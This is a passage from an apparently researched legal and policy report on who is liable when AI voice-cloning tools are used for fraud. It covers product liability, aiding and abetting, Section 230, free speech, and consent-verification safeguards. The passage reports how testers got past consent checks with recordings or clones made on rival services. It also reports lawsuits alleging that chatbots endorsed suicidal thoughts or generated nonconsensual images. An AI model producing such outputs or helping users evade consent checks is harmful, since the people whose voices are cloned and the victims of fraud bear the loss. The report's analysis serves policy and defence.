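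The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and providing no way to report problems. A plaintiff could also present a missing consent check as a design choice, since it closely resembles a missing age check. The provider would argue that the speech itself deceived the mother, but the words mattered less than the likeness of the voice, which comes from the software's central function.

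*Garcia* is also relevant to a developer whose model another company runs. Conway let the claim against Google continue on the theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. Making similar technology public wouldn't have been enough. A publisher that only posts a voice model has done less than Google allegedly did, but a plaintiff could still argue that the model itself was a defective component.

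Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places *Garcia* in a wider trend of courts examining how software is designed instead of ruling that it is not a product. But law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. No appeal court reviewed the decision. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability.

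Newer cases have left the question open. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to those features. A plaintiff can evidently win on negligent design without proving that the software is a product.

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts, or told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put challenges to the complaints on hold, so it didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. That spring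 a federal judge let a related case over a murder-suicide continue, but he decided only whether it overlapped too much with a state court case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

The closest parallel to voice cloning is a proposed class action over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had create sexualized images of real women without their consent. The claims include design defect and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*), and the ABA Journal reports that the negligence claim concerns a failure to use standard safety measures. In September 2026 a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, without deciding whether the claims are valid (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The company also denies liability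 in a British lawmaker's suit over fake images of her (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026).

A win for the women would do more for people whose voices were copied than for people who lost money, because the women are suing as the people depicted. The chatbot cases concern death, injury or psychological harm. Even if all these courts decided that AI software is a product, a plaintiff who had lost only money would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

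### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to change their laws. The 1985 directive still governs models already on the EU market, unless somebody modifies them so much that they count as new products.

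Several of the new rules would help a defrauded person. She wouldn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, which weakens a defence based on the fraudster's crime.

But she can't recover the money under the Directive, which covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It states that "pure economic loss" doesn't trigger liability by itself. Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so a mother with a diagnosed trauma might recover the cost of therapy if she could prove a defect. She still couldn't recover the ransom, because that loss resulted from the deception and not from the trauma. A defrauded company couldn't claim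 at all, since only natural persons can.

Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a voice model would normally be exempt. A company such as Alibaba might not be, because the Directive can cover software that a business gives away as part of its commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's model into a paid service, the company can be liable for defects in the model, but the volunteer can't.

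The Directive leaves other national claims in place, and these differ between countries. French law has a broad rule on fault that can cover purely financial losses, while the main German provision on negligence protects listed interests such as health and property, but not wealth in general. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such national claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

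### Bills in Congress

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A year later, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties were still pressing for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Rogue AI agents that carry out cyberattacks were a main concern.

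The definition of harm in such a bill would matter more to someone in Del Mastro's position than the definition of a product. A federal right to sue for financial loss would remove the obstacle she faces under state negligence law, but she would still have to identify the tool and show that a safer design would have stopped the fraud.

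## Liability for assisting fraud, and the defences of Section 230 and free speech

A fraud victim can also sue the provider for knowingly helping the fraudster. If the claim is proven, the provider is secondarily liable for the fraud. The economic loss rule is much less of an obstacle than in negligence, since lost money is the usual harm in a fraud case, but the plaintiff needs far better evidence of what the provider knew. The provider may also have defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

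### Fraud, knowledge and substantial assistance

A plaintiff who sues for aiding and abetting fraud must prove that somebody committed a fraud, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant gave it substantial assistance. The fraud would be the easiest of these for Deborah Del Mastro to prove, because she paid after believing the caller's lie. She wouldn't have to sue the caller as well, but she would have to show whose software he had used.

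California's version of the rule, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), requires the defendant to know that the other person is doing wrong and to give "substantial assistance or encouragement". A provider that only should have known doesn't meet this test, so the standard is harder to meet than the "reason to know" standard in the FTC's shelved supplier clause.

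To judge whether help was substantial, courts often turn to *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The federal appeals court in Washington held the burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, liable for the death even though she wasn't there, because she had regularly helped him turn stolen goods into money and violence was a foreseeable risk of his burglaries. The court considered the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, and her state of mind. By the same reasoning, a provider could be liable for a fraudulent call it didn't know about, but only if it had helped the caller in a similarly deliberate way.

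### Knowing that some customers are criminals

Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions make it hard to base a claim only on a provider's general knowledge that some customers commit fraud.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in a wrong before a company could be liable for aiding it. The family of a man killed in a 2017 terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism, alleging that the companies had knowingly let the Islamic State recruit and raise money on their platforms for years. The Court accepted that, on the family's account, the companies knew they played some part in the group's activities. But the companies had treated the group like any other user, and the family never alleged that the gunman had used the platforms. The Court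 rejected the claim because it saw only a failure to keep criminals off a service open to everyone.

The Court also treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so less direct help requires stronger proof of knowledge. This is somewhat better for a fraud victim, because a hosted cloning service helps more directly than a social network does. It generates the deceptive voice at the fraudster's request.

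*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied the same principles to products. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. The justices had little doubt that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, they ruled 9-0 that the complaint didn't plausibly show aiding and abetting. Mexico hadn't identified specific sales, and the manufacturers sold through distributors they didn't control. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). A developer that licenses its voice-cloning model to several hosting companies could make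 the same argument if one of them served fraudsters.

Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so state courts don't have to follow them in ordinary fraud cases. They will probably influence state courts anyway, because the Court took its definition of aiding and abetting from the common law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, suggests that *Taamneh* could clarify what aiding and abetting means wherever a statute leaves it undefined.

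In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court wrote that a supplier might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold very dangerous goods to a terrorist group. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), about a company that mailed morphine to an illicit operation in far more than normal amounts. The size of the orders was a warning about the buyer. An account that clones dozens of unrelated voices in a week might give a hosted service a comparable warning.

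### Copyright cases on tools with honest and dishonest uses

Copyright law has a longer history with tools that have both honest and dishonest uses, although it is only an analogy for fraud. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its buyers could copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the machine was capable of substantial lawful use, such as recording a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the defendants' file-sharing software also had lawful uses, but the Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducing infringement because they had promoted the software as a way to infringe.

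The latest case is the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a monitoring firm working for music companies sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of connections used for illegal file-sharing. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. To prove this intent, a plaintiff must show that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge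 plus material contribution.

The majority's reasons were particular to copyright, so the same rule may not extend to fraud, where it would let a general-purpose cloning service safely ignore every complaint it received. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the Court was unwilling to go beyond its own precedents. State fraud law already recognizes aiding and abetting, so a court could apply it without expanding the law.

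Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion, joined by Justice Jackson, is a better guide because it applies the common law. In her view, a court can infer intent when a defendant knows that a particular wrong is substantially certain to follow and goes ahead anyway. On this view, Cox avoided liability because the notices identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, could have been using.

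### Four kinds of provider

These rules would probably lead to different results for different providers.

| Provider | What it knows | How it helps | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertises deception | That it is attracting fraudsters | Encourages them and supplies the software | Liable, if the plaintiff can trace the clone to it |
| Ignores repeated reports about an account | That a particular customer is a fraudster | Keeps generating speech for him | Plausibly liable to his later victims |
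| Has ordinary safeguards | That some customers commit fraud | Gives everyone the same service | Not liable |
| Publishes open weights | That some users will commit fraud | Releases the files before any fraud | Not liable, unless it also helps a particular fraudster |

A service that tells customers they can fool a stranger's family into sending money is in much the same position as the companies in *Grokster*. A lack of safeguards would be further evidence of intent, but not enough by itself. Milder marketing is harder to judge. An app that offers prank calls in celebrity voices encourages deception but not theft, and a court might well find that it hadn't encouraged fraud.

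Reports of abuse matter most when they concern a particular account. Suppose the police tell a hosted service that a customer used a cloned voice to demand a ransom, and the service keeps generating speech for him. The service knows which account is responsible and can see each new script, whereas Cox couldn't see its subscribers' traffic. The customer's next victim would have a good argument that the service knowingly helped him. The victim in the original report wouldn't, because a defendant must know of the wrong when it helps. Victims of other customers would have to show that the service assisted fraud so pervasively that it aided every customer's fraud.

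The material itself may make the fraud obvious. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), people who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. One showed Savita Subramanian, a well-known market expert at Bank of America, offering free stock tips in a WhatsApp group. Federal judge Richard Seeborg found the ads so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta actually knew of the fraud because the ads had passed its review. Meta replied that software did much of the reviewing, but Seeborg said it couldn't plead ignorance because it had chosen to use that software. He thought Meta might have known even earlier, when the scammers asked its AI tool to produce such ads.

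This reasoning would help a plaintiff if the fraudster typed a ransom plea into a hosted service. But a screenwriter could type the same words, so the script alone would seldom prove that the provider knew of the fraud. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticizes the judge's superficial treatment of when a machine "knows" something. The ruling could also leave a service that screens scripts more exposed to liability than one that does not.

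Seeborg let a negligence claim proceed too, although the plaintiffs had lost only money. The economic loss rule often bars such claims, but he thought it didn't apply because Meta's contract with its users didn't cover the conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts this, since California's gas leak decision applied the rule to parties with no contract at all. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the whole case under a federal statute that bars many state-law claims over misleading statements about securities, so no jury considered either theory. That statute wouldn't affect claims over a ransom call, but it could bar some claims over a celebrity's cloned voice recommending shares.

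A hosted service that makes reasonable checks and closes accounts when it learns of fraud would almost certainly defeat a claim that it assisted the fraud. A service that only asks users to tick a consent box probably wouldn't be liable for assisting either, because a poor check is evidence of carelessness, not of knowledge of the fraud.

The publisher of an open-weight model has an even stronger defence, because it gave everyone the same files, usually before the fraudster had chosen a victim. It could lose that defence if a user on the project's support forum explained that he wanted to sound like somebody's daughter to get money, and a developer helped him adjust the settings. The developer would then have knowingly assisted a specific fraud.

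### Wilful blindness and criminal charges

A provider that avoids learning about fraud may still be liable. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court borrowed the concept of wilful blindness from criminal law and defined it as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A service that told its staff to delete fraud reports unread might meet that definition. It is less clear whether a service that never set up a way to report fraud would, because it may only have been negligent. Courts differ on whether wilful blindness can replace actual knowledge in a civil claim for aiding fraud.

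Federal prosecutors can charge someone who aids a crime as if that person had committed it. They must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to help the crime succeed. The operator of a cloning service built for fraud gangs would be an obvious target, but a provider that merely had weak checks would not.

### Section 230 and who creates a cloned voice

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person libelled in a Facebook post can therefore sue the author but not Meta. The protection doesn't cover information that the company helped to create or develop. Courts usually look at whether the company contributed materially to what made the content illegal.

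Cloned speech is hard to classify because the customer supplies the script and the recording, while the model creates the sound. A provider would argue that the customer chose the lie and the person to imitate, and that the model works the same way for an audiobook as for a ransom call. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, make this argument about generative AI in general, because a model's output depends on the user's input.

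The provider could also cite *Suddeth v. Meta*, which Seeborg decided on the same day in March 2026 as his first ruling in *Bouck*. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used in fake investment ads, and they blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claim, because the scammers alone had chosen to use the likenesses and invent the endorsements. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend the complaint, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that Meta has raised the defence again.

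A plaintiff like Del Mastro would answer that her daughter never spoke those words, and that no recording of them existed until the provider's model made one. *Bouck* supports her, because Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage on the grounds that its AI tool had allegedly generated some of the text and images in the ads. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an ad about 10% weekly returns, and it added a line about no longer "living paycheck to paycheck". Goldman suggests that, on one reading, the ruling leaves anything new that a model generates outside Section 230. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, also thinks it doesn't protect AI output.

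The comparison with *Bouck* has a weakness, because Meta's tool allegedly wrote false claims of its own, whereas a cloning model reads out the customer's script. But in a fake kidnapping call, one of the main falsehoods is the speaker's identity, which the model conveys through the sound of the voice. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), another judge in the same district thought it could be enough that Meta's tools had shaped how scam ads looked. For a hosted service, the plaintiff's argument seems better, although no court appears to have decided the point for a cloned voice.

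Courts may decide a related case first. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who say that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. As in voice-cloning fraud, a user allegedly supplied a real person's likeness and the model created something new from it.

Section 230 applies differently to companies that don't generate the speech. A website that only hosts voice models uploaded by other people has a strong defence, because others supplied the files. A developer that publishes its own model can't make that argument. It would also struggle to claim that it was providing an online service when a fraudster ran the model on his own laptop.

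Courts have had few chances to decide how the law applies to AI output. OpenAI won a lawsuit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, but it did so under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* contrasts *Forrest* and *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which the same federal court held that Section 230 protected a platform that used AI to moderate posts. The difference makes sense because a moderation tool controls which posts stay up without adding to their content.

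### Design claims, exceptions and reform

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned Snap's own design and didn't depend on anything a user had posted. A plaintiff could similarly describe a voice-cloning tool's missing consent check as a design flaw. Meta is contesting this kind of argument after a California jury found that its design had harmed a young user. Meta told the trial judge that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

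In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of lengthy and costly lawsuits. The ruling also increases the pressure on providers to settle, and a small voice company might settle a case it would eventually have won.

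Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), while the Third Circuit let a state publicity claim proceed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A person whose voice was copied might therefore have a better chance of overcoming a Section 230 defence in Pennsylvania than in California.

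Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that a judge struck down a California law that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of political candidates when users reported them near an election. The judge relied on Section 230 and did not decide the free-speech arguments. Such a law is more vulnerable to Section 230 than a duty on cloning services would be, because it concerns posts that other people wrote.

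Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill (Fortune, 2025). Such an exclusion would make little difference to a hosted cloning service if other courts follow *Bouck*, but it would matter more if they accept that the customer alone is responsible for the speech.

### Free speech and duties on the tool

The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. A state can punish someone who lies about a kidnapping to get money, whether or not he uses a cloned voice, and a provider that knowingly helps him can't use free speech as a defence. Duties that apply to every user of a cloning tool are easier to challenge on free speech grounds, because most cloned speech is lawful and some of it is political satire.

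A law requiring the speaker's consent for every clone, for instance, would let a president veto a comedian's imitation. If the law applied regardless of the message, a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show an important interest and avoid restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used that test in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision helps a state that wants consent checks, but Texas was keeping minors from material they had no right to see, whereas a consent law would also block lawful imitations. An exception for satire would make the law easier to defend, but fraudsters would try to use it too.

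Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people, is the closest current test of a legal duty on the companies that provide an AI tool. xAI sued to stop the ban. In September 2026 federal judge Donovan Frank let the state enforce it while the case continues, so the state can fine companies that enable such images, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Frank noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing the images, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). But he also relied on xAI's delay in suing until days before the law was due to take effect, and he hasn't made a final decision on whether the law is valid. A state has an equally strong interest in preventing fraud, but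 a consent rule would affect every cloned voice, whereas Minnesota banned only one kind of output.

Restrictions on open-weight models also raise the question of whether publishing software is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that computer code is speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A state could use the same argument to defend a ban on releasing voice models without safeguards. The publisher would reply that a voice model has many more lawful uses than the DVD program, and that the ban would stop researchers from sharing their work. It is unsettled whether model weights, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read, count as speech.

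Whether a model's output counts as speech is also uncertain. In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, Judge Conway wasn't prepared at such an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. A cloning service would probably do better to assert its customers' rights than its own, because claiming the cloned speech as its own expression would undercut its Section 230 argument that the speech came entirely from the customer.

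## Checking that the speaker consented

Many claims against a hosted service depend on whether it tried to find out if the speaker had consented. Consent verification means checking for that consent instead of relying only on the user's statement. It mostly applies to hosted services, since anyone running an open-weight model can delete the check.

### What each safeguard compares

Hosted services use six main safeguards. Only one, the live-read statement, requires the speaker to do anything. The others depend on what the customer says, who the customer is, or what the customer does with the voice.

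| Safeguard | What goes in | What the service compares | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tick-box declaration | The user's claim to have permission | Nothing | Any user who lies |
| Live-read consent statement | A new recording of the speaker reading set words | The words with the script, and the voice with the uploaded sample | Recorded or synthetic speech that passes as live |
| Blocked public figures | The uploaded sample | The voice with a stored list of well-known voices | Everybody who isn't on the list |
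| Identity and payment checks | A name, phone number, payment card or identity document | The details with outside records | Stolen identities, and real customers with bad intentions |
| Scam-script filter | The text the voice will speak | The text with known scam phrases and patterns | Reworded scripts and innocent-looking lines |
| Logging and account bans | Account activity and complaints | Past use with the service's rules | The first fraud, and a banned user who opens a new account |

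A full live-read check makes two comparisons. The software transcribes the new recording and compares the words with the script, which should be different each time so that no old recording contains it. To check that the person reading is the speaker in the uploaded sample, the software also turns both recordings into speaker embeddings and measures how close they are. Comparing the voices alone wouldn't distinguish a fresh statement of consent from any other recording of the same person. Some services also look for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker or a model instead of a live person.

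A list of blocked voices protects only famous people. ElevenLabs' list, No-Go Voice, covers hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. It should stop someone from cloning Joe Biden's voice, but it wouldn't include Deborah Del Mastro's daughter and probably wouldn't include the managing partner of a law firm.

A script filter would also have had little to work with in the Del Mastro call, because a man made all the threats.

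Identity checks don't show that the speaker consented to being cloned, but they make it easier to find a fraudster who has left a real name or a payment card. Logs also help trace fraudsters, though usually after the damage is done. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the cloned Biden message and then tightened its policy on public figures, as GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reports, but the calls had already gone out.

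### Errors in both directions

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes a user who lacks the speaker's consent, and a false rejection when it refuses a user who has it. The service chooses how closely two recordings must match, and a stricter setting reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 100,000 cloning requests a month and that 1,000 of them lack consent.

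| Setting | False acceptance rate | Unauthorized clones passed | False rejection rate | Honest users refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 20% | 200 | 1% | 990 |
| Medium | 5% | 50 | 3% | 2,970 |
| Strict | 1% | 10 | 8% | 7,920 |

At the medium setting, the service refuses 950 unauthorized requests and 2,970 honest ones, so about three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes. This happens because honest users far outnumber dishonest ones. One failed check is therefore poor evidence that a customer is a fraudster, which matters for claims that require the provider to have known of the fraud. Moving to the strict setting would stop 40 more unauthorized clones and turn away 4,950 more honest users.

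Most of those users could try again, but the fraudster could too. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would pass is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A service therefore has to limit attempts, and an account that keeps failing with different voices is a much better warning sign than a single failure.

The check also never works for some people, which the averages don't show. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists people who have lost the ability to speak among the technology's legitimate users. Suppose 200 of the 99,000 honest requests come from such people, who have only old recordings of themselves. Requiring a live reading excludes all 200 at every setting, but this adds only 0.2 percentage points to the false rejection rate. Someone whose speech is failing might be able to read the statement but no longer match a recording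 from five years ago. The service could handle these requests by hand, perhaps with identity documents and a letter from a clinician. That costs more per voice, but there should be few such requests.

A low false acceptance rate can also mislead if the developer measured it by pairing recordings of different people at random. Convincing synthetic speech is harder to reject than a random stranger's voice, so a system that does well on this test may still accept synthetic speech submitted by a fraudster.

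### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports assessed products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, much as a fraudster would use a clip from social media. They also read the privacy policies and sent the companies questions, according to Gradient Flow.

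ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let the researchers proceed after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got around this with a recording. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami describes as hard to fake except with a clone from another service. A fraudster could therefore get past Descript's check by using a competitor with a weaker one, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

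The companies knew little about their customers. Claburn, a journalist at The Register, reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Descript, which had the best consent check of the six, was therefore among the least able to identify its users.

Consumer Reports chose its small sample to show a range of approaches, so "four out of six" isn't an estimate for the whole market. Some companies didn't answer the questions, and the researchers had to take the others' answers largely on trust. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* (2024) had earlier examined eight tools and similarly found that most made little or no effort to confirm consent. The two tests overlap considerably, since both included ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, but they suggest the weakness lasted at least several months.

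Consumer Reports recommended that companies get a unique recorded consent statement from the speaker, collect customers' credit card details, and block harmful scripts. It also suggested that they consider supervised cloning, in which customers can't make a clone unaided. It later counted a spoken consent script and the collection of identifying information among "the most basic precautions".

It also recommends that companies collect as little data as possible and let customers choose to have nothing retained, which conflicts with some of its other advice. Collecting less data protects honest customers, whose voices are sensitive data, but a service that deletes the uploaded clip and the script also deletes what a fraud victim would need to connect the service to her loss. A company could keep a short record of who made each clone and when, and discard the audio sooner.

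### Senator Hassan's letters

On 16 April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED about scams. In the letters, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she cited both the Consumer Reports and the Proof News tests. She asked ElevenLabs, among other things:

- whether it blocks phrases that are common in scams, and how often it updates the list
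- how many users it has banned for scams, how it stops them from returning, and when it reports them to the police
- whether it requires live audio, or authentic recordings of the speaker that aren't public
- how many attempts at cloning without consent it caught before the software produced a voice, and how many only afterwards
- what share of attempts to clone blocked public figures it stops
- whether its contracts determine who is liable for misuse.

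The most useful answer would be how many attempts the company caught before cloning and how many after, because this would give outsiders a first idea of how often a check fails. The count would still leave out every clone the company never detected. The question about recordings that aren't public is also sensible, since the clips a fraudster has are public ones.

Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* notes that Hassan asked directly about the design of the products. A plaintiff in a design defect case could compel a company to answer many of the same questions.

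Hassan also raised a problem that consent verification can't solve. ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", and she suggested that romance scammers could misuse such voices. A romance scammer doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular, so they could still defraud someone even if the actor behind each voice in the catalogue had consented.

Senator Hassan didn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and public figures, and automated and human reviews to find violations. Lovo, Speechify and VEED didn't immediately respond. None of the four appears to have published a full reply, and Hassan can't compel one by herself because she is in the minority party.

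### What the companies do now

The most detailed later evidence comes from tests of Speechify that the Consumer Federation of America ran with law students at UCLA for a complaint it sent to regulators in July 2026. Signing up required only an email address. To clone a voice, the testers had to tick a box and type a name. If they recorded in the browser, they also had to read a script aloud, but the software accepted audio that didn't match it. Users who uploaded a file could skip the reading.

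The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire message. They also submitted typical scam scripts, including a grandchild begging for $5,000 in bail and a boss who needed gift cards. The software read them all without a warning. According to the complaint, users could bypass the paid subscription required to use a cloned voice, so payment cards wouldn't reliably have identified them.

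This is an advocacy group's case against Speechify, and no regulator has to accept it. But the tests are specific and easy to repeat, and some of the evidence comes from the company's own website, where it said the technology could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

| Company | Consent check in Consumer Reports' test | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | Declaration only | In 2026 it told Axios that it blocks public figures and reviews use |
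| Speechify | Declaration only | In 2026 the Consumer Federation of America found a declaration and a script that the software didn't check |
| Lovo | Declaration only | No later independent test appears to be public |
| PlayHT | Declaration only | No later independent test appears to be public |
| Resemble AI | Live recording, which researchers got past | No later independent test appears to be public |
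| Descript | Recorded consent statement | No later independent test appears to be public |

ElevenLabs' position is harder to judge than the table suggests. Biometric Update reports that in 2025 the company listed customer screening and a "voice CAPTCHA", a prompt to read something aloud, among its existing safeguards. But Consumer Reports cloned a voice there after making only a declaration, so the prompt evidently didn't apply to every way of making a clone. In its statement to Axios, as reported, the company didn't explain how it confirms an ordinary speaker's consent.

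VEED, which wasn't in the Consumer Reports test, required users to record a long set passage before cloning, according to Why Try AI's *Free AI voice cloning tools*. This is more demanding than a tick box but a weaker test than asking for a new sentence each time.

### Whether the checks reduce fraud

Consumer Reports, Proof News and the Consumer Federation of America all tested whether they could clone a voice. Their results show that a fraudster would have had little trouble doing so with several products. None of the three organizations measured how much fraud followed, or whether fraud fell when a company added a check, so their results can't show how many people would have kept their money if the products had been stricter.

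A study of fraud would need to follow confirmed cases. Researchers could compare the number of frauds per 10,000 new voices before and after a service introduced a check. They would also need to look for an increase at services that hadn't changed, because a check that only moved fraudsters elsewhere would still lower the first service's fraud rate. Such a study would be difficult because victims seldom know which tool produced the voice. A hosted service's count of refused requests can't replace confirmed cases, since most refusals in the invented figures above are of honest users.

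In *The AI Deception Machine*, his testimony to the Senate, Ben Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America argues that the problem isn't confined to overseas scam compounds or people misusing open-source AI, because the tools are openly sold and widely advertised. If many fraudsters use whatever is easiest to find, even an imperfect consent check would stop some of them. That seems plausible for casual offenders but less so for organized gangs. Winters supports his claim with the rise in total scam losses, but those figures don't show which tools were used.

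### Laws and bills on consent checks

American legislators have mostly proposed penalties for cloning a voice without consent, and have let companies decide how to confirm consent. The NO FAKES Act takes this approach. Liability gives companies a reason to check only if they expect to face it, and the bill's protection for general-purpose tools removes much of that reason.

State bills have come closer to regulating the tool. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers five states and gives the position in early August 2026:

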